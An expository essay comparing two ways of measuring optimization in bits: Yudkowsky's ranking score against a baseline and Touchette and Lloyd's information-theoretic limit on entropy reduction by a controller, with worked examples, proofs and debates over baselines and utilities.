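# Two ways of counting optimization in bits: how highly the outcome ranks, and how much information the controller has

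## The question and the concepts it needs

In the theory of agency, optimizing means steering a system toward outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. In control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, controlling a system means acting on it so that it ends in a narrow range of states despite noise and an uncertain starting state. Success can be counted in bits, the unit of information theory, in both fields, but the two counts measure different things.

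Suppose a coin toss sets a switch to on or off, and its owner wants it on. A device senses the position and flips the switch if it is off, so the switch always ends up on. An optimization theorist could count this as one bit, because "on" is the better half of the possible outcomes and hitting a target that fills half of the possibilities counts as one bit (a quarter would count as two). A control theorist could say that the device removed one bit of uncertainty, since the position was unpredictable before and is certain now, and that it used one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Do the two descriptions measure the same thing, or do they agree here only because the switch has just two positions?

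Both literatures contain this switch. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, imagined a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and an operation that forces it to the good setting. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, used a single bit that a controller can either keep or flip. Forcing the switch works whatever its initial position, but a controller that can only keep or flip the bit must first find out its value. Putting both switches into one model helps show what this difference amounts to.

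### The model

The model covers a single step of time. Write X for the state of the system at the start, A for the action and Y for the state at the end. (Touchette and Lloyd write X, C and X′.) Each is a random variable with finitely many values, and their joint distribution has three factors:

p(x, a, y) = p(x) · p(a|x) · p(y|x, a)

The first factor is the distribution of initial states. The second is the policy, the rule for choosing an action based on the state. The third is the dynamics, which determine the probability of each final state given the initial state and the action. With the keep-or-flip switch, p(on | off, flip) = 1 and p(on | on, flip) = 0. With the forcing operation, p(on | off, force) and p(on | on, force) both equal 1.

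Touchette and Lloyd classify actions by their effect on uncertainty. Flipping swaps the two positions, so it preserves uncertainty about the position. Forcing removes that uncertainty because it sends both positions to the same one. An action with a random result, such as a flip that fails one time in ten, can add uncertainty.

A real controller has a sensor and an actuator, the part that moves things. Touchette and Lloyd treat the two as one device, assuming a noiseless connection between them. Their model therefore excludes any information that the sensor picks up but that never affects the action.

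### Entropy, information and divergence

Entropy, in Claude Shannon's sense, measures how uncertain a random variable is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A switch set by a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a dial with eight equally likely positions has 3 bits, and a switch that is on nine times out of ten has about 0.47 bits. The entropy reduction is H(X) − H(Y), which is positive when uncertainty has fallen.

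Touchette and Lloyd require the entropy of Y itself to fall. It is not enough for Y to become predictable to someone who knows the controller's state. An engineer who reads a sensor knows where the switch is, but the switch is still exactly as random to everyone else, and only acting on the switch can change that.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the initial state:

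I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A)

Here H(X|A) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. In the opening example, the action "flip" reveals that the switch was off and "keep" reveals that it was on, so H(X|A) = 0 and I(X;A) = 1 bit. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the mutual information drops to 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and A are independent.

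The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution p departs from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

One can read D(p‖q) as the average evidence, in bits per observation, for p over q when p is the true distribution. If p describes a switch that is on nine times out of ten and q describes a fair one, D(p‖q) is about 0.53 bits and D(q‖p) is about 0.74. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not an ordinary distance, though it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the joint distribution p(x, a) from the product p(x)p(a), which is what the joint distribution would be if state and action were independent. The entropy of a variable with n possible values is log n minus the KL divergence of its distribution from the uniform one, so the first switch has an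 entropy of about 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits.

One theorem about KL divergence does a great deal of work in this subject. According to the data processing inequality, passing two distributions through the same noisy step cannot increase the KL divergence between them. To see why, let p and q be distributions over x, and let p′ and q′ be the distributions over y that result when the same step acts on each. Now compute the divergence between the two joint distributions of x and y in two ways. Taking x first gives D(p‖q) and nothing more, since the step from x to y is identical in both cases. Taking y first gives D(p′‖q′) plus a remainder. The two totals must agree:

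D(p‖q) = D(p′‖q′) + average over y of D( p(x|y) ‖ q(x|y) )

The remainder is an average of KL divergences, so it cannot be negative, and D(p′‖q′) can be at most D(p‖q).

Suppose p describes a switch that is certainly on and q describes a fair one, so the divergence is 1 bit. If a fault then reverses the position one time in ten, the first switch is on with probability 0.9 and the second is still fair. The divergence is now 0.53 bits, and the remainder accounts for the other 0.47. Someone trying to tell which of two sources produced an observation cannot do better with a blurred copy than with the original. A step that loses no information, such as a reliable flip, leaves the divergence unchanged.

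The dynamics p(y|x, a) are a step of this kind, from pairs of state and action to final states. So when two policies act on the same system, the KL divergence between their outcome distributions cannot exceed the KL divergence between their distributions of state-action pairs.

### Policies, preferences and baselines

A policy is blind if its action is independent of the initial state, so that p(a|x) = p(a) and I(X;A) = 0. It is sighted if its action depends on the state, so that I(X;A) > 0. The terms follow *Proof Explained*, a guide to Touchette and Lloyd's main theorem. Control engineers call blind control open-loop and sighted control closed-loop. A hand brake is open-loop because it does the same thing however fast the car is going.

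If a fair coin sets the starting position of the keep-or-flip switch, every blind policy leaves 1 bit of entropy, while the sighted policy of the opening example leaves none. A blind policy can still use statistics. If the switch starts on nine times out of ten, a designer who knows this can make the device always keep, which holds the entropy at 0.47 bits. Choosing between keeping and flipping by coin toss would raise it to 1 bit. If the device can force the switch on, a blind policy of always doing so also brings the entropy to zero.

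Yudkowsky's count needs two more ingredients, a preference ordering and a baseline distribution. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worst to best but, unlike a utility function, doesn't specify how much better one is than another. For example, if the owner of an eight-position dial prefers higher settings, the ordering puts 8 above 7 and 7 above 6. A baseline distribution gives the probability of each outcome without the optimizer. If the undisturbed dial is equally likely to stop at any position, the baseline probability of 7 or better is 2/8, so a device that brings the dial to 7 scores two ranking bits, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of 1/4.

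The model of X, A and Y does not determine the baseline. "Without the optimizer" could mean the system left alone, the system under random actions, or a plain count of possible states, and these can give different baselines.

### Where the two counts come from

Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, developed ranking bits while trying to define intelligence. He wanted to measure how small a target a mind can hit, and took logarithms because the odds soon become extremely small. For example, a trillion random shuffles of the letters in a book would not come close to producing a play as good as Shakespeare's. He also described the result as a kind of entropy relative to a preference ordering. Forcing a switch into the setting its owner prefers means dumping a bit of physical entropy somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, but the owner cares only about the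 switch, not the photon. The ranking count was thus described in terms of entropy from the start, which is probably one reason why readers compare it with results from control theory.

The control count is older. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, W. Ross Ashby (1956) described a game on a table of letters. A disturbance picks a row, a regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome. If no column contains the same letter twice, a regulator with three moves facing nine disturbances cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below 9/3 = 3. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. He first gave the regulator a target letter, but dropped the target for the proof and asked only how few different outcomes there could be.

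Ashby went on to prove a version in Shannon's entropies. If X stands for the disturbance, A for the regulator's move and Y for the outcome, it comes to

H(Y) ≥ H(X) − I(X;A)

on condition that, given the move, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. This is already a limit on what information can buy, for systems in which no single move reduces uncertainty by itself. Many systems do not meet the condition, since some disturbances fade without any response. A later summary, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, allows for this by subtracting a further constant for buffering.

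Physicists reached a similar limit by studying Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that lowers the entropy of a gas by observing its molecules. Seth Lloyd (1989), in *Use of mutual information to decrease entropy*, showed that the demon can lower the entropy of its surroundings, with no compensating increase, by the amount of its unused memory, which is the maximum entropy of its recording device minus the device's initial entropy. For a gas and a recording device of human scale, the effect is negligible. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, extended the idea to controllers in general. They proved that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system can lower the system's entropy by at most one bit beyond what blind control could achieve. Their 2004 paper gave a new proof and examined when a controller reaches the limit.

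### Why anyone compares them

The relationship between the two counts is interesting because it could let an observer infer what information a system has from its behavior, without examining its internals. Suppose a system keeps bringing about high-ranking outcomes from many different starting points. If nothing can steer that well without information about its surroundings, then the system's success is evidence that it has such information. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem supports an inference of this form. When a policy reduces entropy by more than any blind policy could, the excess is a lower bound on the mutual information I(X;A).

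A related result concerns knowledge of how the world changes, rather than of its present state. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) assumed that all possible transition rules for an environment with n states and m actions were equally likely beforehand. They proved that a deterministic policy optimal for any non-constant reward conveys exactly n log₂ m bits about those rules. With ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits.

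*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* argues that the good regulator theorem, which Ashby later proved with Roger Conant, establishes that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the state of the system and then acts on it. The regulator may not reconstruct anything itself, so the paper disputes the theorem's reputation for showing that every good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. The device in the opening example, for instance, shares a full bit with the switch but could consist of a sensor and a relay.

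Touchette and Lloyd's theorem bounds the reduction of uncertainty, but the success that people observe and want to explain is usually success at a goal, such as winning a game or keeping a room at the right temperature. The theorem applies to such cases only if there is some way to convert ranking bits into bits of entropy reduction.

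## Counting how highly an outcome ranks

Any rule for converting one count into the other has to start from an exact formula for ranking bits. Yudkowsky's simplest version, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, needs only counting. Suppose a system has N possible outcomes and ends in outcome y. Then

R(y) = −log [ (number of outcomes ranked at least as high as y) / N ]

The second best of eight outcomes scores −log(2/8) = 2 bits, as when the dial is brought to 7. The best scores 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit and the worst 0.

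Counting treats every outcome as equally likely. For a general baseline distribution q, the share becomes a probability:

T(y) = Σ q(y′), summed over every y′ ranked at least as high as y

R(y) = −log T(y)

T(y) is the chance that the system would reach an outcome at least as good as y without the optimizer. If a worn eight-position dial stops at 7 or 8 half the time when nobody touches it, a device that turns it to 7 scores 1 bit instead of 2. The score can't go below zero, so a saboteur who always causes the worst outcome gets 0 bits.

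Tied outcomes share a score. A commenter under the post imagined a puzzle with eight states: six equally bad ones that score 0, a better one that scores 2 bits and a best one that scores 3 bits. A solver that reaches the better state twice and the best state once has averaged 7/3 bits, but three runs are a small sample. If it reaches the best state in 9,999 runs out of 10,000, its long-run average is almost 3 bits. The commenter proposed averaging the score over the outcomes the solver is likely to produce, which gives mean ranking bits, Σ p(y) R(y), where p is the distribution of outcomes with the optimizer present.

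Biologists arrived at the same formula without mentioning preferences. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) use a quantity called functional information in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, and credit it to Jack Szostak and coworkers. The functional information of a configuration is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of all possible configurations that perform some function at least as well. An RNA strand of n units has 4ⁿ possible sequences, so a uniquely best sequence has 2n bits. An enzyme can have high functional information for the reaction it speeds up and close to zero for most others. Wong and colleagues point out that computing the fraction requires knowing how well every possible configuration performs, which nobody knows for most complex systems. Ranking bits are hard to compute for the same reason.

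### What the score leaves out

The formula takes an ordering of outcomes, a measure over them (a plain count or a baseline distribution) and the one outcome achieved. Nothing else about the optimizer or its owner affects the result. If the best of eight outcomes became a trillion times more valuable, achieving it would still score 3 bits.

The score doesn't depend on effort either. Another commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks for a program that must output ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same, so only two strings qualify and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the bits must form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings qualify, so the score is lower, though any programmer would find this task much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a person sees the short solution at once. Someone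 who could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed would find the first task harder.

The score therefore reflects how hard an outcome is to reach by random guessing, which can be very different from how hard it is to work out. A comment under Stuart Armstrong's 2012 post *How to measure optimisation power* compares two problems. Finding the number that must be added to x to get z takes only subtraction, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding the true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. One can choose examples of each that a random guess is equally likely to solve, and then a pocket calculator that does the subtraction gets the same score as a machine that can solve every such formula.

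The score also leaves out the number of trials. Critics in that thread complained that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility in turn, would always get the maximum score. The reply was that the score applies to the outcome achieved. A search that runs out of time before finding anything achieves nothing, and ten minutes of searching may score differently from ten years. This works if the score is for a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, but it gives no score for an algorithm by itself.

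The formula also doesn't record how the outcome came about. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post imagined a village idiot who has been told the password to an enormous bank account and can now bring about far more than Einstein could. Yudkowsky did not equate the score with intelligence, which he described as efficient optimization across many domains. Another commenter imagined a machine whose only goal is to keep a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. The machine can score only about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a structure around the sun to power its search for evidence that the coin is gone.

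Enlarging the space of outcomes can raise the score without making the task harder. A program that must print the smallest possible number will print 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, 0 is the best of 10¹⁰ outcomes and scores about 33 bits. If it has room for twenty digits, the same output scores about 66 bits.

### Scores without an optimizer

Suppose nothing is optimizing, so that the outcome Y is simply a draw from the baseline q. How high will it score? To reach t bits, Y must be an outcome for which T is at most 2^−t. Take the lowest-ranked outcome with this property and call it y*. Every outcome that scores at least t bits ranks at least as high as y*, so the chance of getting one of them is at most T(y*), which is itself at most 2^−t. Therefore

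P( R(Y) ≥ t ) ≤ 2^−t

An undisturbed system scores 10 bits or more at most once in 1,024 tries, whatever the ordering and whatever the baseline.

The mean follows from the same bound. The average of a non-negative quantity is the area under the curve that gives its chance of being at least t, so

mean of R(Y) ≤ ∫ 2^−t dt = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits,

with the integral running from 0 to infinity. If outcomes are many, untied and individually improbable, the bound is nearly exact and the mean is close to 1.44 bits. With fewer outcomes it is lower: about 1.09 bits for eight equally likely untied ones, 0.5 for a fair switch, and 0.63 for the puzzle with six tied states.

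A mean of 1.44 bits is therefore no sign of optimization, which matters for any comparison with control theory. A controller that does nothing to a system in equilibrium reduces entropy by zero bits but still averages a positive number of ranking bits, because every outcome gets credit for the ones ranked below it and no outcome gets a negative score to offset that credit.

### The likeness to a p-value

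T(y) is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if some hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that no optimizer was at work, and an outcome's rank measures how extreme it is. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, recommend converting p-values into bits by taking −log₂ p, which they call the S-value. Ranking bits are the S-value of this test.

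They explain that a result worth s bits is as surprising as s heads in a row from a fair coin. The conventional threshold for statistical significance, p = 0.05, is 4.3 bits, slightly more than four heads in a row, while particle physicists require nearly 22 bits before announcing a discovery. If a device achieves the second best of eight outcomes, that is as surprising as two heads in a row.

The likeness also shows how to combine scores from repeated runs. Adding them is misleading, because each run contributes about 1.44 bits on average even when nothing is optimizing. Greenland and Rafi's *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values* (2020) treats this average as noise and gives the distribution of the total, which can be used to calculate how surprising a total is. Ten runs that score 2 bits each add up to 20 bits, but an undisturbed system with many untied outcomes reaches a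 total of 20 or more about 12 percent of the time, so the ten runs provide only about 3 bits of evidence against chance. The statistician I. J. Good had earlier subtracted the expected amount from each score, which makes low scores negative.

Yudkowsky interpreted his measure in Bayesian terms, as how surprised an observer would be by the outcome if there were no optimizer. He concluded that highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. Bayesian updating uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual outcome under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. T(y) is a tail area, so it also counts all the better outcomes that did not happen, and it uses only one of the two hypotheses.

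In the commenter's example, any optimizer that might be present is known to exert at least 100 bits, and the outcome scores 10. A result at least this good has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening without an optimizer. An optimizer would never produce a result as low as 10 bits, so the outcome is evidence that there is no optimizer.

The commenter allowed that the Bayesian reading works if an optimizer is equally likely to exert any number of bits. Even then, the score differs from the weight of the evidence. Suppose an optimizer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 bits. For a system with many untied outcomes, each extra bit doubles the likelihood ratio in favor of an optimizer, as Yudkowsky's reading would suggest. But a 10-bit outcome favors an optimizer by about 15 to 1, not 1,024 to 1, because the optimizer's probability is spread over the whole range. Greenland and Rafi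 report that, for a restricted class of alternative hypotheses and p-values below 1/e, this ratio is at most 1/(−e · p · ln p). For p = 1/1,024, the limit is about 54 to 1.

Another problem is that an observer can choose the preference ordering after seeing the outcome. Any string of 30 coin tosses ranks first in some ordering and so scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky answered that positing an optimizer with certain preferences makes sense only if stating those preferences, and the optimizer's power, shortens the total description of what one observes. An ordering made to fit a random string takes about as many bits to state as the string itself, so it doesn't shorten the description. Neither does attributing a desire for heads to a coin that always lands heads, since it is shorter to say that it always lands heads.

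### The dispute over the baseline

Rafi and Greenland stress that a small p-value counts against the hypothesis and the background assumptions together, and can't show which of them failed. Likewise, a high ranking score can mean that an optimizer was at work or that the baseline was wrong. How to choose the baseline, and whether any choice can be objective, is the most disputed part of the measure.

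Suppose the owner of a tidying robot thinks a room would have only a 1-in-2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits.

One objection is that these bits describe the owner's beliefs rather than the robot. Someone who knew exactly how the robot works would not be surprised to find the room tidy. The more an observer knew about an optimizer, the less optimization they would see, and an observer who knew everything would see none. A programmer who wrote an optimization algorithm, and so knew where it would end up, would have to conclude that it doesn't optimize.

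One reply is that the score was always conditional. It measures how surprised an observer would be if they assumed there was no optimizer, and it can be calculated without believing that assumption. An observer who takes the robot into account is no longer surprised, but the score stays the same. A related reply distinguishes optimization from its measure. Optimization is a system's movement up an ordering, and the bits measure how much of it there was, much as length measures how much of an object there is without defining what an object is.

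Another reply is that the 11 bits depend on what would have happened in the room without the robot, not on uncertainty about the robot. If the owner learns more and lowers the chance that the room would have ended up tidy without the robot to one in a million, the score rises to 20 bits, so more knowledge can raise the score as well as lower it. Anyone who dislikes imagining what would have happened can instead set up the same messy room many times, with and without the robot, and record how often it ends up tidy.

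These replies defeat the objection as stated, but not a modified version of it. Suppose the room's future without the robot is fully determined, and an observer knows everything about it. If the room would have stayed untidy, T is zero and the score is infinite. If someone would have tidied it anyway, T is 1 and the score is zero. A score of 11 bits can arise only if the baseline contains some randomness, which might come from an observer's ignorance, chance in the dynamics, or the choice of which rooms to include in the experiment. The experiment provides a record of the baseline, but someone still has to decide what to hold fixed.

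It is also unclear what removing the optimizer means. Suppose a friend drives a visitor through an unfamiliar city to the airport, with three choices at each of ten intersections and only one route that works. Against a baseline of random turns, arriving scores about 16 bits. But the visitor fully expects to arrive, and doesn't expect the friend to turn at random. To construct the baseline, the visitor has to set aside the fact that the driver has a destination while keeping everything else they know about the car and the city, which requires already knowing which part of the world is the optimizer. If the baseline is instead another ordinary driver, the friend scores close to zero.

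In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky used this last effect to explain why people say that machines show no intelligence. He argued that people take for granted the solutions that are obvious to a human and measure only what goes beyond them. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a 2024 essay from the research program AI Safety Camp, makes the choice explicit by naming a reference agent to compare against. The reference agent could do nothing, act at random, or take the same actions as the real agent but without regard to the state.

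A plain count of conceivable outcomes is the only baseline that requires no such decision, but it gives absurd results when the space of outcomes is too broad. If "the laws of physics hold" ranks above a trillion imaginable ways of breaking them, the universe scores 40 bits just because its laws hold as usual. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly asked whether the principle of least action is infinitely intelligent, since it picks out a moving body's path from all the paths one could draw. Both score zero when the baseline is what physics would have produced anyway.

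The choice of variables also matters. The comparison makes sense only if Y describes the room and leaves out the robot. If Y included the robot, a tidy room with a robot in the corner would be a different state from a tidy room without one, and a baseline that excludes the robot would give the first state zero probability.

### Ordering or utility

Decision theorists usually describe preferences with a utility function, which contains more information than the ordering used to count ranking bits. Whether a measure of optimization should use this extra information is a separate dispute.

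*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* examines proposals by Alex Altair, who holds that an ordering of states is enough to define optimization. On his view, a system optimizes whenever its state reliably moves up some ordering, and this requires no agent. Gas spreading through a container moves up the ordering by entropy, and evolution optimizes although no part of the biosphere does the optimizing. Utilities are needed only when something must choose between gambles, as agents must but a ball rolling downhill does not. For example, if five outcomes run from A, the worst, to E, the best, the ordering doesn't determine whether a 30 percent chance of B and a 70 percent chance of D is better than a 40 percent chance of A and a 60 percent chance of E.

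The essay replies that the problem returns when someone compares two optimizers whose results depend on chance. One might achieve the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise, while the other usually achieves the second best and occasionally the fourth. The ordering alone doesn't determine which optimizes more. Converting the ranks into bits and averaging them gives an answer, but this treats the bits as numerical values, and the best optimizer is then the one with the highest expected value.

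This criticism is correct about mean ranking bits, and the values involved may have little to do with what the owner wants. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4 to the owner and are equally likely by default, so they score 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits. A device that always achieves the middle outcome has 0.58 mean ranking bits, while one that achieves the best or the worst on a coin toss has 0.79. But the first is worth 3 to the owner and the second is worth 2 on average. If the default changes so that the worst outcome happens 50 percent of the time, the middle one 10 percent and the best 40 percent, the first device has 1 mean ranking bit and the second has 0.66. The safe device now scores higher than the risky one because the default changed, although the owner's preferences did not.

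Armstrong raised a simpler complaint in *How to measure optimisation power*: the score measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. If an AI's solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, he wrote, the AI is nothing to fear. A commenter answered that the small improvement is a property of the problem, not the optimizer. Suppose every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization then secures at least 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The commenter is right that the number of bits is still accurate, but it doesn't measure how much difference an optimizer makes, which is what Armstrong wanted to know.

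One way to make a score in bits take account of utilities is to keep the formula but weight each outcome by how far its utility exceeds that of the worst outcome. T then becomes the share of this excess that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the example with values 0, 3 and 4 and equal default chances, the best outcome has 4/7 of the excess and scores 0.81 bits. But an outcome that cannot happen can remove almost all the effect of the utilities. Adding a catastrophe worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening changes the excesses to 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004, and the score rises to 1.58 bits, practically the same as without any weighting.

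A theorem explains why such repairs are difficult. Let p be the distribution of outcomes that the optimizer produces, q the baseline and u the utility function, with finitely many outcomes. Six requirements on a score seem reasonable:

- The score changes continuously with p, q and u.
- Multiplying u by a positive number does not change it.
- Adding a constant to u does not change it.
- It is zero whenever p and q have the same expected utility.
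- It is higher for one p than for another whenever the expected utility is higher.
- It is linear in p: if a coin toss decides which of two policies to run, the score is the average of their scores.

The second and third are there because an agent's choices between gambles determine its utility function only up to these changes. Leave aside an owner who is indifferent between all outcomes. Then a score meets all six requirements exactly when it has the form

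c · ( E_p[u] − E_q[u] )

where E_p[u] and E_q[u] are the expected utilities under p and q, and c is a positive factor that may depend continuously on q and u but not on p. To cancel the owner's choice of units, c must halve when u doubles, and adding a constant to u must leave it alone.

The proof is short. Because the score is linear in p, it is the average of some value v(y) assigned to each outcome. Because the score rises with expected utility, v ranks all gambles in the same order as u. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that two functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. The fourth requirement fixes the constant, leaving only the factor c.

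Some scores meet the requirements. One is the gain in expected utility divided by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. In the example, it is 0.17 for the device that always achieves the middle outcome and −0.08 for the coin toss. The impossibility comes from a seventh, informal wish that the measure reveal something expected utility doesn't. The requirements strictly contradict each other only if the indifferent owner is included. The second requirement keeps the score unchanged as all of u shrinks toward zero, but continuity and the fourth requirement would make the score approach zero.

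Mean ranking bits satisfy the second, third and sixth requirements and violate the rest. They are positive even when p equals q, and they are higher for the coin toss than for the more valuable device. They are also discontinuous. If the third best of eight outcomes gradually improves until it ties with the second, the score for achieving the second drops at that moment from 2 bits to 1.42.

Giving up linearity instead allows a measure in bits that does depend on utility. The measure is the smallest KL divergence D(q‖p′) from the baseline q to any distribution p′ whose expected utility is at least as high as the optimizer's. This is the smallest change from the baseline that could have done as much good, so changes that don't help the owner add nothing to the score. A matching term with a minus sign covers losses. For a fair switch whose owner wants it on, a device that leaves it on nine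 times out of ten scores 0.74 bits. A device that always leaves it on scores infinity, because the off position has positive probability under the baseline and zero probability under p′. If the divergence is reversed to D(p′‖q), the always-on device scores 1 bit, which is also its score in ranking bits.

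## The limit that information sets on entropy reduction

The control count is the entropy reduction H(X) − H(Y), and Touchette and Lloyd's theorem limits how large it can be. Touchette (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems*, introduces the theorem with the example of a signalman at a railway junction. Each train arrives on one of several tracks, and the signalman must connect that track to the single line ahead. The signalman needs one bit of information per train if there are two equally busy tracks, and three bits if there are eight. If the tracks simply merge, trains can pass without a switch and the signalman needs no information. The theorem has one term for the entropy reduction that the machinery can achieve without information and another for the further reduction that information makes possible.

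### The theorem and its proof

Write B for the blind maximum, the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any initial distribution. It depends only on the dynamics. Theorem 10 of Touchette and Lloyd's 2004 paper is

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

Engineers had already studied feedback in terms of entropy. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits the first such analysis to H. L. Weidemann, who treated the sensor and actuator as a device that transforms information.

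A blind policy gains nothing by choosing its action at random. Random choice makes the distribution of Y a mixture of the distributions that the separate actions would produce, and the entropy of a mixture is never below the average entropy of its parts. At least one of the actions, taken every time, would therefore reduce entropy by as much or more. So B is the largest reduction that a single fixed action can achieve from any start.

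To prove the theorem, pick one action a and look only at the runs in which the sighted policy chose it. In those runs the initial state has the distribution p(x|a), and the final state has the distribution

p(y|a) = Σ p(y|x, a) p(x|a), summed over x

A blind policy that always took action a would produce exactly the same result if the system started from p(x|a). No blind policy can lower entropy by more than B, so

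H(X|A=a) − H(Y|A=a) ≤ B

This holds for every action the policy uses. Averaging over the actions, each weighted by how often the policy takes it, gives

H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B

On average, learning the action cannot make Y more uncertain, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A). Replacing H(Y|A) with H(Y) can only lower the left side:

H(X|A) − H(Y) ≤ B

Adding I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A) to both sides gives the theorem.

In effect, a sensor sorts the possible initial states into groups, one for each action, and the controller then applies a blind action to each group. The sorting contributes I(X;A) bits, and the action contributes at most B bits. The groups may overlap, because a noisy sensor can lead to different actions from the same state.

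Touchette and Lloyd's original proof of 2000 used conservation of entropy instead. They enlarged the system to include the controller and an environment, chosen so that the whole evolves reversibly and its total entropy stays constant. Any entropy that leaves the system must then either appear in the rest or draw on a correlation that already existed between the two. The later proof makes it easier to see when a controller falls short of the limit. The definition of mutual information gives an exact equation:

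H(X) − H(Y) = I(X;A) − I(Y;A) + [ H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ]

The bracket is the average reduction within the groups, which is at most B. The term I(Y;A) is the information that the action still gives about the final state. A controller reaches the limit only if the bracket equals B and I(Y;A) is zero, which means that knowing the action would not help someone guess the final state.

### Why the blind maximum covers every start

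The theorem would be false if it made the seemingly more natural comparison between a sighted policy and the best blind policy from the same initial distribution. Touchette shows this with a particle in a box.

The box has N cells, and the particle is equally likely to be in any of them. A controller can push a piston to the left or to the right. Pushing left squeezes the particle into the leftmost cell if it started in the left half, but lets it spread over the whole box if it started in the right half. Pushing right does the reverse. The controller's sensor detects only which half the particle is in.

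Suppose there are 1,024 cells, so that H(X) is 10 bits. The sighted controller always pushes toward the side where the particle is. The particle ends in the leftmost or the rightmost cell with equal probability, so H(Y) is 1 bit and the reduction is 9 bits. A blind controller that always pushes left catches the particle half the time and otherwise lets it spread, so H(Y) is about 6 bits and the reduction is about 4. With 1 bit of information, the sighted controller reduces entropy by about 5 bits more than the best blind controller.

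The extra reduction comes from the piston. Once the sensor shows that the particle is in the left half, 9 bits of uncertainty remain, and a push to the left removes all of them. A blind controller could do the same if the particle always started in the left half, so B is at least 9 bits and the theorem allows a reduction of at least 10 bits. In the proof, B has to apply to the distributions p(x|a), which can differ greatly from p(x). Since p(x|a) depends on the policy, a bound that holds for all policies has to cover all distributions. Touchette notes that for one particular policy and starting distribution, it is enough to take the maximum over p(x) and the distributions p(x|a). The 2004 paper specifies the range of starting distributions, which the 2000 paper did not.

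A popular summary of the theorem is that one bit of information allows at most one bit of entropy reduction. This is correct relative to B, but one bit can allow five bits more reduction than a blind controller could have achieved in the same situation, or more than five in a larger box.

The wide maximum can also make the bound uninformative. If the particle's entropy falls by 9 bits and B is at least 9, the bound implies nothing about the controller's information. The same happens whenever some available action sends every state to the same state. For a system with n states, B then equals log n, the most entropy the system can have, so no reduction can exceed B. Suppose a device senses a switch and flips it if it is off, which takes one bit of information. If the device could also have forced the switch on whatever its position, B is 1 bit and the theorem no longer implies that the device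 used any information, even if it never forces the switch.

B cannot be negative in a system with finitely many states, because every action leaves at least one distribution unchanged. The amount of information that an observer can infer from the theorem is therefore at most the entropy reduction.

### One bit and an unreliable sensor

The keep-or-flip switch is Touchette and Lloyd's main example. They call it a controlled-NOT controller, after the logic gate that flips one bit when another bit is 1. Keeping and flipping both preserve entropy, so B is zero and the theorem becomes

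H(X) − H(Y) ≤ I(X;A)

With a perfect sensor, the action reveals the initial position, so I(X;A) = H(X). The switch always ends up on, so the reduction is also H(X). The two sides are equal, so no smaller general bound is possible.

Now suppose the sensor is wrong with probability e. The controller flips when it should keep, or keeps when it should flip, with the same probability. The switch therefore ends up on with probability 1 − e, and its final entropy is that of a biased coin:

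h(e) = −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e)

If the switch is equally likely to start on or off, the entropy reduction is 1 − h(e). The mutual information is also 1 − h(e), because the two readings are equally likely and, once the position is known, the reading depends only on whether the sensor erred. With an error rate of 10 percent both are 0.53 bits, with 25 percent both are 0.19 bits, and with 50 percent both are zero. Both are 1 bit for a perfect sensor and also for one that is always wrong, although the sensor that is always wrong leaves the switch off instead of on.

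The equality fails if the switch is more likely to start in one position than the other. Suppose it is initially on nine times out of ten and the sensor errs one time in ten. The entropy is 0.47 bits both before and after the controller acts, so the controller has not reduced it, even though its action carries 0.21 bits of information about the initial position. The sensor is almost certainly right when it reads "on", but it is wrong half the time when it reads "off", because the switch is initially off as rarely as the sensor errs. Flipping the switch after an "off" reading is therefore as likely to turn it off as on.

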